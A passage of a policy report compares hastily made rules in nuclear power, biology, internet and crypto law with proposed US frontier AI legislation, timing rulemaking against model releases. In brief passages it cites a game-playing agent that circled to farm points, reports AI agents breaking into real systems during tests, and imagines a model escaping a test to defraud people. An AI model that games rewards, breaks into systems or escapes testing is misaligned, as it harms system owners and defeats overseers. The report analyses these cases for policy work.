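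None of the bills is close to becoming law. The original FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Like the CLARITY Act, all of them will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them by then. Democrats will then control both chambers, but to enact a bill they will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Maloy is the only Republican who formally backs any of the three current bills. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, whose name is no longer on the bill they wrote together.

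## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares fifteen of the rules that reactor engineers, biologists, legislators and financial regulators wrote before they had much practice to rely on. "First alarm" is the year someone influential first pressed the issue that the rule addresses, and choosing that year is partly a judgment. The last column covers survival, revision, compliance and fit, in that order.

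| Rule | First alarm | First binding rule | Years | Practice borrowed | Means of revision | Who could enforce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule for reactor sites | 1947 | 1948 | 1 | None on siting | Officials' judgment | Atomic Energy Commission | Dropped within about a decade; not revised; obeyed; lost its fit once reactors had containment |
| Reactor siting criteria | 1947 | 1962 | 15 | Radiation limits, pressure-vessel code | Agency rulemaking | The Commission and its successor, by licence | In use; revised 1996; mostly obeyed; weaker fit as cores grew |
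| Gene-splicing guidelines | 1973 | 1975 interim, 1976 full | 2–3 | Tumour-virus laboratory rules | Own procedure from 1978 | NIH, through grants | In force; revised often; mostly obeyed; fit now loose |
| Online indecency ban | 1995 | 1996 | 1 | Part of the obscenity test | None | Federal prosecutors | Mostly struck down 1997; not revised; untested; poor fit |
| Section 230 | 1995 | 1996 | 1 | Law on bookshops and wire stories | None | Courts | In force; cut back 2018; courts apply it; good fit for hosting, weaker for recommendations |
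| 180-day email rule | 1984 | 1986 | 2 | Rulings on bank and phone records | None | Courts | Never repealed; never revised; mostly bypassed since 2010; poor fit |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | 1983 | 1984, rewritten 1986 | 1–3 | Trespass law | None | Prosecutors, injured parties | In force; narrowed by judges 2021; often breached on the broad reading; better fit since |
| Copyright takedown | 1995 | 1998 | 3 | Older copyright liability | None | Copyright owners, in court | In force; not revised; large sites comply; strained by volume |
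| Ban on breaking digital locks | 1995 | 1998 | 3 | Bans on cable descramblers | Exemptions every three years | Prosecutors, copyright owners | In force; revised regularly; compliance hard to measure; usable with exemptions |
| Howey test for tokens | 2016 | 1946 test, applied from 2017 | 1 | The whole test | Court rulings, agency guidance | SEC | In force; reinterpreted 2026; patchy compliance; fits start-up sales best |
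| BitLicense | 2013 | 2015 | 2 | Bank supervision | Agency rulemaking | New York's financial regulator, by licence | In force; eased 2020; enforced by large fines; reasonable fit |
| MiCA | 2019 | 2023 | 4 | Share-offering and e-money law | Review due 2027, then legislation | National regulators | In force; changes proposed 2025; uneven compliance; fit unclear |
| GENIUS Act | 2022 | 2025 | 3 | Bank supervision | Agency rules | Bank regulators | Not yet in effect |
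| EU duties for frontier models | 2022 | 2024 | 2 | Product-safety law | Commission can move the threshold | European Commission | In force; too early for the rest |
| California's SB 53 | 2022 | 2025 | 3 | Companies' own frameworks | New legislation | State attorney general | In force; too early for the rest |

### Does haste make a rule brittle?

The last four rules are too new to judge. Of the other eleven, five look durable: the 1962 siting criteria, the gene-splicing guidelines, Section 230, the ban on breaking digital locks and the BitLicense. Other people might classify one or two of them differently.

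Rules made quickly seem to be more brittle, but only slightly. Of the five rules that appeared within about a year of the first alarm, only Section 230 is clearly durable, compared with four of the six slower rules. Assigning the eleven rules to the two groups at random would produce a split at least this unfavourable to the fast ones about 18 percent of the time. Dating the anti-hacking law from its 1986 rewriting, which moves it to the slower group, raises that figure to 35 percent.

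The overall count is no more informative. The eleven are not a random sample, and even if they were, five durable rules out of eleven would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 17 to 77 percent.

Dickinson rejects the common view that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. The square-root rule and the indecency ban support that caution, although the ban failed mainly because of its wording. Slow lawmaking can go just as wrong. Record companies and makers of taping equipment had argued for years about home copying before Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992. Congress assumed that people would soon use digital tape recorders, and the Act's definitions left out music copied from a computer's hard drive. After portable MP3 players appeared, a court ruled in 1999 that the Act did not cover them, acknowledging that this would "effectively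 eviscerate the Act".

### Five explanations

People offer several reasons why some hurried rules last. The table tests five of them against the eleven older rules.

| Rule | Borrowed practice | Built-in revision | One funder or licensor | Cheap, quick evidence | Defenders who benefit | Durable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Siting criteria | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
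| Gene-splicing guidelines | Yes | From 1978 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indecency ban | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Section 230 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Email rule | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Anti-hacking law | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Copyright takedown | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Digital locks | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Howey test | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
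| BitLicense | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Ten of the eleven rules borrowed from existing practice, so borrowing alone hardly separates the two groups. What the drafters borrowed matters more. New York's regulator took over bank supervision along with examiners who knew how to do it, while the drafters of the indecency ban took only one part of the three-part obscenity test. The Howey test carried over whole and suited start-ups that sold tokens to raise money, but the disclosure duties that came with it were a poor fit for them.

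Only two of the rules had their own revision procedure, and both lasted. So has the Price-Anderson Act on nuclear insurance, which Congress must keep renewing. But the siting criteria, Section 230 and the BitLicense lasted without such a procedure. Officials could amend the siting criteria and the BitLicense by ordinary rulemaking, and judges could adjust Section 230 case by case, all without waiting for Congress. Nobody changed how the email rule worked until a court refused to apply part of it, twenty-four years after it passed.

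Dependence on one funder or licensor is the best explanation of compliance. A company could not run a reactor without a licence, and few biologists could work without grants. Dependence doesn't explain whether a rule suits its purpose, since the Commission itself abandoned the square-root rule, and it has no effect on organisations that don't receive the funding, as NIH found with private companies. The size of the community matters too. After the gene-editing method CRISPR appeared, scientists called for a moratorium on editing human embryos to create children. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had done so, and he later received a three-year prison sentence. Vermeer notes that other researchers had known and had not stopped him, and contrasts the small group that kept the 1974 pause with a later field that had more people, more money and deeper ethical disagreements.

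Evidence was both quick and easy to gather only for gene splicing, where it let NIH relax its rules with some confidence. The siting criteria lasted without such evidence, perhaps because so few accidents tested them. In cryptocurrency, evidence of fraud came quickly, but it did not help a judge classify a token sold on an exchange. Copyright takedowns produce plenty of evidence, but companies keep much of it private. Evidence improves a rule only if the people who can change the rule can see the evidence and have a reason to act on it.

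All five durable rules had defenders who gained from them, but so did three that have aged worse. Financial investigators wanted to keep their access to old email, and employers liked suing under the anti-hacking law. By contrast, no industry or profession depended on the indecency ban, though it passed the Senate easily. Having such defenders therefore helps explain why a rule survives, but it is weak evidence that the rule is good.

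### How long American laws last

*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) covers far more laws than these and examines why Congress amends some significant laws soon after passing them and leaves others alone. Political conditions at the time of passage affected the odds of amendment, as did court rulings and later political shifts. Laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws passed by strong, unified ones, whose members were better able to protect them from later change.

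Maltzman and Shipan count a law as durable if Congress has left its original bargain untouched. By that measure, the 180-day email rule scores very well, and NIH's guidelines, which improved with almost every amendment, would score very poorly. Their finding that laws passed under divided government tend to be amended sooner is still useful for forecasting. If Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027, it will do so under divided government and would probably amend the law early, which may be an advantage in a field that changes this fast.

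Outright repeal is much rarer. Ragusa and Birkhead's *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015) counts eighty-nine major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. It finds that repeals cluster when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority, as Republicans did in 1994. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes the paper's statistical model, in which repeal becomes more likely as the coalition that passed a law loses its seats, and less likely as the House and Senate move further apart. Most laws stay on the books by default, so Section 230's thirty-year survival is weaker evidence of its quality than it seems.

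### Do expiry dates help?

A sunset clause sets a date on which a law lapses unless lawmakers renew it. The legal scholar Gersen points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if nobody acts, but that the difference matters a great deal because passing any law is hard. Adler and Walker (2023) want Congress to resume renewing regulatory statutes regularly, with expiry dates where necessary, because it seldom updates old ones.

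Expiry dates may also help a law to pass. Underhill and Ayres (2022) suggest that they make partisan compromise easier. Fagan and Bilgel (2015) tried to measure the effect in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, using bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. Sponsors may add a sunset clause because a bill is in trouble, which would hide any benefit, so the estimate required a factor that influenced the choice of a clause but did not otherwise affect the bill's prospects. The study used the number of children each legislator had. The estimated average effect on a bill's chance of passing was sixty percent, and about twenty percent for the bills that had such clauses. Both figures assume that family size has no other connection with legislative success, which is difficult to check.

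Research on whether expiry improves the rules themselves is weaker. Bar-Siman-Tov's (2017) study of the Israeli parliament, summarised in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that temporary laws grew from 3.5 percent of legislation in the first parliament to 15.4 percent in the nineteenth. Contrary to the usual assumption, most of them expired, but the study found little sign that legislators used them to experiment and learn.

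Many American states began adopting sunset reviews of their agencies in 1976. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) reports that earlier studies found no gain in efficiency and no difference in spending, since agencies usually won renewal through inertia. The paper itself compares states over about sixty years and estimates that sunset provisions raised output per person by 59.8 percent, an implausibly large effect for a review procedure. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary of the same research, gives 27 percent and reports a smaller effect when the analysis drops poorly matched states. A second method produced a robust result only for Tennessee. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of state regulation, but having fewer rules does not necessarily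 mean having better ones.

*Lasting Legislation* uses tax law to argue against expiry dates, because budget rules there encourage Congress to make tax cuts look cheaper by passing them temporarily. Expiry dates can pose a further problem for safety rules. Price-Anderson has been fairly easy to renew because the nuclear industry wants it renewed, but if a rule cost a few large companies money and protected everyone else a little, those companies could let it expire just by delaying the vote. Requiring a review while the rule stays in force avoids that risk but puts less pressure on Congress to act.

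### Laws written after a scandal

The best-known argument about hurried legislation concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telephone company, had collapsed after accounting frauds. Between June 2001 and June 2002, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business fell from 28 to 20 percent. The House passed a bill in April 2002, but the Senate did not act until July, after news of WorldCom's false accounts broke and with elections four months away.

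Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, examined four of the Act's requirements: fully independent audit committees, a ban on buying certain non-audit services from a company's auditor, a ban on loans to executives, and executive certification of the accounts. Romano concluded from existing research that these were unlikely to help investors. For example, fully independent audit committees did no better than those with an independent majority. This research was available to Congress, but Romano found that legislators ignored it and adopted proposals that advocates had been promoting for years. She proposed giving emergency laws an expiry date, perhaps with an outside panel to review the evidence first. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) describes how she later applied the argument to banking rules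 written after the 2008 crisis.

Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies and reached a milder view. They found that the Act had survived almost intact and that its direct costs had fallen over time. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, although the research could not show whether the Act was the cause or whether its benefits exceeded its costs. Coates also knows the subject from practice, and told a House committee that he had spent seven years monitoring a large financial institution for the government (Coates, 2025).

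Coates and Romano disagree less than their tone suggests. The four provisions Romano criticised did not include the new board that oversees auditors, which Coates and Srinivasan treat as central. The most criticised requirement, that auditors check each company's internal controls, is also the best example of revision. Congress had left the details to the board, which relaxed its standard in 2007. Most companies in a government survey reported that the changes had meaningfully reduced their costs. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for small companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently.

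So the Act adapted without an expiry date, because an expert body could loosen the rules it had written. That is encouraging for the FRONTIER Act, which borrows much of its auditing language from finance and gives its under secretary similar powers over most of its rules. Romano's criticism applies to a different danger, that lawmakers will use an AI disaster to pass existing proposals that would not have prevented it.

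### How proxies fail

Many of the brittle rules failed because they relied on a badly chosen or outdated proxy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, explains such failures by analogy with AI research. Researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming that boats earned points by racing well. The program drove in circles, crashing into other boats and collecting bonuses, and never finished the race. A law can fail in the same way when its purpose, wording and practical effect do not match.

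A rule is overinclusive if it catches harmless conduct and underinclusive if it misses harmful conduct. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars was overinclusive because its definition covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to replace the definition. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on putting nuclear weapons "in orbit" was underinclusive because the Soviet Union designed missiles that would come down before completing an orbit.

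The closest precedent for compute thresholds is the limit the United States placed on exports of powerful computers in the 1990s. In 1991, the limit was 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed that, so the government raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million in 2000, an average of roughly one doubling a year. Meanwhile, buyers learned to link many permitted machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The limit was then too strict for single machines and useless against clusters, but the government kept using theoretical operations per second as its measure until 2006.

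*The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that compute thresholds will likewise become both too strict and too weak as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. The cost of training a basic image classifier to a given accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021.

Companies can also exploit a proxy on purpose. After the United States restricted certain AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia altered its products to fall just under the limits and sold them in China. A year later the Commerce Department tightened the rule and put it into effect in less than a week. Capability tests face the same pressure, because developers have reasons to do well on whatever they must report. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* argues that oversight needs a way to detect when its own measurements are failing, and that replacing each worn-out test with a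 better one is not enough.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* proposes modest remedies. Drafters should avoid proxies where they can, state the rule's purpose in its text, review the rule often and let agencies update it quickly. The paper concedes that agencies often treat reviews as a formality and that there is little evidence on whether purpose statements work. Quick updating has the best record among these cases, but it requires an agency with the authority to change a rule and the staff to notice when it needs changing.

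### Frontier AI beside the older cases

Governments should find it fairly easy to identify whom to regulate, because only a few companies train the most capable models. In this respect, AI is more like nuclear power in 1960 than the internet in 1996. But no American agency controls a licence or grant that those companies need, and the fines in SB 53 are small. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments have concentrated on what the rules should require and neglected the institutions and processes needed to make and apply them. She proposes registers of frontier models and autonomous AI agents, among other measures. A register would give regulators a dependable list of whom to inspect, which NIH already had in its grant files.

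Evidence about frontier AI arrives quickly, as it did for gene splicing. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so part of what evaluators learn about one model doesn't apply to the next, whereas the K-12 bacterium stayed much the same while biologists studied it. Evidence about rare AI catastrophes comes no faster than evidence about rare reactor accidents did. Millions of harmless conversations are weak evidence of whether a model would help somebody make a weapon if asked in the right way.

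Mistakes can be reversed only in some cases. A company can withdraw an AI model within hours if the model runs on its own computers, which is faster than anyone can clean up after a reactor accident. It can't recall a model once the weights have been published or stolen. Biologists could use Brenner's idea of bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, but AI developers have no dependable equivalent.

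Rules on reactor sites worked well enough whether or not other countries had them, because most of the danger stayed near the plant. The consensus on recombinant DNA looked international, and Vermeer notes that five Soviet scientists joined it at Asilomar, but their government was secretly running a biological weapons programme. Frontier AI is closer to cryptocurrency, where a company can serve customers from almost anywhere, as FTX did from the Bahamas. European law applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, but no treaty binds the leading developers in the United States and China to common safety rules. American companies have already cited their rivals as a reason to loosen their own safety rules.

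### RAND's comparison

Vermeer's RAND study compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four characteristics: whether the technology poses serious risks, has both civilian and military uses, is hard to enter, and depends on physical things that governments can control. Nuclear technology has all four. Encryption is risky and has both kinds of use, but it is easy to enter and mostly a matter of knowledge, which helps explain why export controls failed. Vermeer then matches three possible futures for AI with these precedents:

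- If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on controllable equipment, governments could copy parts of nuclear governance, including an international agency.
- If the risks are minimal, they could leave most decisions to private bodies, as with the internet.
- If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, genetic engineering is the better guide, and governments should be wary of repeating the encryption controls.

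Much of this holds up, especially the warning about trying to control things that people can copy. But Vermeer puts great weight on consensus, and several durable rules had little of it. Electricity companies and the safeguards committee both disliked drafts of the siting criteria, and many companies left New York over the BitLicense. In those cases, an agency's power to refuse a licence made up for the disagreement. Vermeer also judges that recombinant DNA had no military use at the time of Asilomar, but Soviet weapons scientists soon found one.

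Some of his assessment is out of date. In 2024 he thought descriptions of AI catastrophe were less detailed and rigorous than those of nuclear war. They are probably still less precise, but two companies have since disclosed that their agents broke into real computer systems during tests, so at least one part of the scenario is no longer speculative.

The larger difficulty is that one of his futures may turn into another. A model that only a handful of companies can afford to train belongs in the first category. But if the computing needed to match it halves every eight months, many more groups could build its equal within three or four years, which would move it into the third category. Nuclear-style controls could then fail for the same reason the encryption controls did, unless the people running them had planned for the change.

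## How much time frontier AI oversight has

If many more groups can build today's most capable models within a few years, regulating a handful of large companies will be enough only for a limited time. The speed at which governments can write rules therefore matters, as does how far the models will have advanced by the time the rules take effect.

### How long rules take

American agencies usually publish a proposed rule, collect comments and then issue a final version. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, timed sixteen rules that four agencies finished between 2006 and 2008. The rules took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final rule, and individual rules took from about one year to nearly fourteen. The average was just over one year at the SEC, just over three at the Department of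 Transportation, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency and seven at the FDA. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all agencies or rules.

For most of the sixteen rules, agencies spent at least as long preparing the proposal as turning it into a final rule. Officials told GAO that rules usually take longer when they raise new issues, and may move faster when Congress or a court sets a deadline. Both would apply to frontier AI rules. The closest parallel in the sample may be the safety requirements for private human space flight, which took a little under two years when the industry had hardly begun.

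Other estimates vary with the method. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a finding by Public Citizen, a consumer group, that economically significant rules took about two and a half years from their first listing on the government's regulatory agenda. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* puts the average at 4.4 years when the agency also published an early notice that it was considering a rule. The libertarian Cato Institute doubts that delay is a general problem. Its *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median at 13 months, but the figures range from about a year at the agency that runs Medicare to a decade at the one responsible for workplace safety. A median also doesn't show how long the slowest rules took, and Cato apparently measures from the proposal, which leaves out the drafting that GAO counts.

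Agencies can save time by issuing a rule without first proposing it, and GAO found that they did this for about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010. The FRONTIER Act would hold its new under secretary to the ordinary procedure, which allows this only for "good cause", and companies could challenge a good-cause claim in court. Even with a deadline from Congress, the OCC took fifteen months to finish its stablecoin regulation.

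European technical standards are slow too. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies to write standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025. The bodies were still working on them in November 2025, thirty months after the request. The code of practice for general-purpose models took a little over nine months, from the end of September 2024 to July 2025. Its drafters had to consult widely, but the standards bodies have to reach consensus among national delegations.

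### How fast the models are changing

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend. The index measures performance on tests, so it is only a rough guide to danger.

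Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting contests.

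The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much faster progress. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but changed position largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate on Patel's podcast. But Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

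These people are partly answering different questions. A single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the institute's milestone for years, while AI might transform research much earlier. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results, so some members may have changed their minds since.

Oversight is needed before any of these dates, because a model can break into a computer system without being able to outperform every lawyer and accountant. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026.

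### A worked timeline

Suppose Congress passes the July version of the FRONTIER Act in the middle of 2027. The bill gives officials 180 days to write its main rules, but they might take much longer. The dates below rest on these assumptions:

- The president signs the bill on 1 July 2027. This is optimistic. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and sponsors must start again in the new Congress.
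- The under secretary licenses the first private verifier six months after the rules are final.
- The largest developers wait until the last permitted day to hire a verifier, which is a year after that first licence. The verifier delivers its first report six months later.
- Each company replaces its leading model every four months. Anthropic's models roughly fit this pace: METR reviewed its report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, its risk report covered Claude Mythos 5 in July, and Fable 5.2 came out in November. Counting smaller updates would give a faster pace.

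| | Rules in 180 days | Rules in 15 months, like the OCC's | Rules in four years, GAO's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rules | December 2027 | October 2028 | July 2031 |
| First verifier licensed | June 2028 | April 2029 | January 2032 |
| Deadline to hire a verifier | June 2029 | April 2030 | January 2033 |
| First verifier's report | December 2029 | October 2030 | July 2033 |
| New leading models per company before that report | 7 | 9 | 17 |
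| Rise in Epoch's index at 14 points a year | 35 | about 45 | 84 |

Even if the government meets every deadline, a company releasing a leading model every four months could therefore release seven before an outsider gives an official opinion on its safeguards. Over that time, the frontier would have gained more points than it did between September 2024 and September 2026. The count would be four if companies released a model every six months and nine if they released one every three months. If they hired verifiers as soon as the first licence was issued, the count at the four-month pace would fall to four.

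The bill's simpler annual audit would start sooner, because the U.S. House text requires large developers to hire an auditor within a year of enactment, whether or not the rules are ready. Each company would have released about two new leading models by then. But if the rules took four years, auditors would complete at least two rounds of checks against frameworks whose minimum contents the government had not yet set. The safety report that developers must publish with each new model would be the earliest safeguard, because the bill does not delay that requirement.

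The 2028 presidential election is another risk. In the fifteen-month version, the rules would come out a month before it. GAO found that every time the White House had changed parties since 1981, the new administration had recommended that agencies delay and reconsider rules that its predecessor issued near the end of its term. If the rulemaking took four years, most of it would happen under the next administration, whatever its view of the law.

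Under the panel's median forecasts, even the slowest version leaves more than a decade before the milestone. Under Patel's median forecast, the first verifier's report would arrive at about the same time as AI that matches the best experts in every field. Erdil's median leaves ample time, but his estimate still implies about a one-in-five chance that AI will surpass every human expert before even the fastest version produces a report. That chance is large enough to justify faster rules, as long as they don't make mistakes harder to correct.

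### Rely on general law

General law needs no rulemaking because it is already in force. Dickinson argues that the law of torts, contracts and crime can govern new technology, as it has governed earlier inventions. He says people repeatedly marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then legislate. The Catholic Church, for example, first praised the printing press as a "divine art" and later saw it as a threat. In his view, legislators cannot foresee how a technology will develop, and large companies end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. He cites Mississippi's age-verification law for social media as a recent law that favours large companies. Bluesky, a small platform, stopped serving the state, and the even smaller Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

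Lawsuits are slow, though. Ripple's case lasted more than four and a half years without producing an appeals court ruling, long enough for an AI company to release thirteen leading models at the current pace. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that most injury claims end in settlement or dismissal, so few create precedents. Ball also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first standards for AI, based on whichever accident reached them. Compensation is also no use if a disaster kills the people who would have sued or costs more than the company owns.

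Defenders of general law can reply that companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit long before any verdict, and that courts judge real harm instead of guessing at future harm. Ball mainly objects to making developers pay when customers misuse a model. He accepts that a developer probably should be liable if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, and he wrote this more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. General law can therefore deal with some serious incidents now, but on its own it is a poor defence against the rare disasters that the frontier bills are meant to prevent.

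### Start with principles

A legislature could also require companies to keep risks acceptably low and leave the details for later. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends beginning with broad principles and turning them into specific rules as officials learn what works. One of its example principles is "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", whereas a rule might require a particular test that follows a fixed procedure. Rules are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes.

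Under their proposal, a developer might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough. Regulators could also work permanently in the company's offices. Schuett and colleagues would make some requirements specific from the start, such as what information companies must report. For most other subjects, they want even voluntary standards to stay fairly general at first.

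They note that American nuclear regulation largely went the other way, from concrete rules to a more principle-based approach. The rules on reactor sites went from the square-root formula to case-by-case judgment and back to written numbers in 1962.

Schuett and colleagues think the few companies at the frontier are rich enough to cope with uncertainty about how to comply with a broad principle. A more serious problem is that a company can claim to satisfy almost any principle, so supervisors must be able to recognise when it hasn't. Yet Schuett and colleagues' proposal assumes that regulators lack expertise and information. They answer that assessing a safety practice is much easier than designing one, and that officials can consult independent experts while they build their own staff.

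METR's reviews are some evidence for this answer, because its reviewers could tell that Anthropic's argument was inadequate even without much access to the company.

Principles could also shorten the timeline. The FRONTIER Act already requires that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but verifiers can't apply this principle until the licensing rules are finished. Congress could let government evaluators apply it in the meantime. They would make inconsistent decisions at first, as the reactor staff did, but they would gain experience while the rules were being drafted.

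### Let licensed private bodies compete

Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. Agencies are often late to adopt new technology, and Congress may not fund the work even when both parties support it. For example, he notes, the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has relied on outdated computer systems. He proposes that the government license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer that chose one and accepted annual audits would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models.

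The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers. The government would review the private bodies regularly and could revoke their licences. Ball would also regulate the company as a whole instead of individual models, because developers adjust their models so often that the idea of a single fixed model may soon be outdated. He hopes competition would keep costs down and let different methods of oversight develop, including automated monitoring by AI.

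Private bodies competing for clients could also benefit from being lenient. Only a few companies build frontier models, so losing one client might ruin a private body, and the client would know it. European crypto firms can already shop among national regulators in a similar way. A yearly audit would happen only once for every three leading models, while the developer would be protected from misuse claims throughout.

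Ball answers that the government can withdraw the licence of a body that ignores violations, and that a poor regulator with a monopoly would be harder to replace. This answer is sound if officials can spot a lenient auditor, but doing so takes much of the expertise Ball doubts they will have. Having the government assign auditors to companies would remove the reward for leniency, but also much of the competition.

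Private bodies would also have to wait for rules, because officials would first need criteria for licensing them. The FRONTIER Act adopts the licensing idea but requires the largest developers to use verifiers. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not mention any protection from lawsuits in return.

### Act before early choices lock in

The experts Governor Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047 argued in their 2025 draft that "waiting for stronger evidence of impending risk could leave society unprepared". Their main historical example was the internet. They argued that engineers had known about weaknesses in computer security long before 1988, when the Morris worm spread across the network and disabled many machines, and that earlier action could have avoided much of the damage.

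The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls this bad history. Nobody in 1975 had defined the internet protocol, and nobody expected a research network to become a worldwide public medium. A regulator at the time would probably have protected the telephone monopoly and fixed the wrong problems. The group's reviewer also points out that governments backed an official set of networking standards, which lost to the internet's. The reviewer argues that nobody can plan usefully more than three or four years ahead, so people must deal with problems as they appear.

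The reviewer is mostly right about the internet protocol, but overstates how little people knew. One of the worm's methods was to overflow a program's memory, and a study for the US Air Force had described that weakness in 1972. Still, people could know about the flaw without knowing which law would have removed it.

Companies can report incidents and let outsiders inspect their models whatever direction the technology takes, so acting early does not require choosing a design for AI. These steps also leave officials better informed when they make harder choices later. The reviewer's limit of a three- or four-year planning horizon also supports starting soon. In the worked example, the first verifier's report comes two and a half years after the law even if nobody is late, which uses up most of that time.

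Laws can also become hard to change. Congress based the 180-day email rule on 1986 storage costs and has never removed it. The safest early rules therefore collect information and are easy to amend, while fixed technical limits need stronger evidence.

### Slow the models down

Governments could also get more time if companies agreed to develop AI more slowly. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed such limits in November 2026. On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit.

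Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its goals were good. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

Pachocki's proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after its initial training, before the company trains it further on particular skills. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

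perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its models' loss on internal code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, which means it was roughly as uncertain about each fragment as if choosing among 2.7 equally likely options. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone.

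Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected in a reply on 4 December that each company measures loss on its own code, so scores can't be compared across companies. He added that companies could respect a limit on initial training and put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. He warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". In the Anthropic figures he gave, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Perplexity didn't reflect this gap in capability because the gap arose after initial training.

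An outside evaluator could address the first objection by giving every company the same secret text to predict. The second is harder to address because doing so would require a separate limit on later training or on the finished model's abilities. Perplexity would then be one of several measures, and regulators would still need a way to detect companies working around them. Kaplan suggested placing evaluators inside the companies, which neither of OpenAI's essays proposed.

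Even a good measure would not make companies comply. Ball notes that companies may already run into antitrust law when they share safety information directly with each other, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could raise the same problem. Chinese developers would also have to join, or the others would have a reason to leave. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause partly because its rivals had made no such promise. However, OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, to its own disadvantage, so a company can stop for a while without an agreement.

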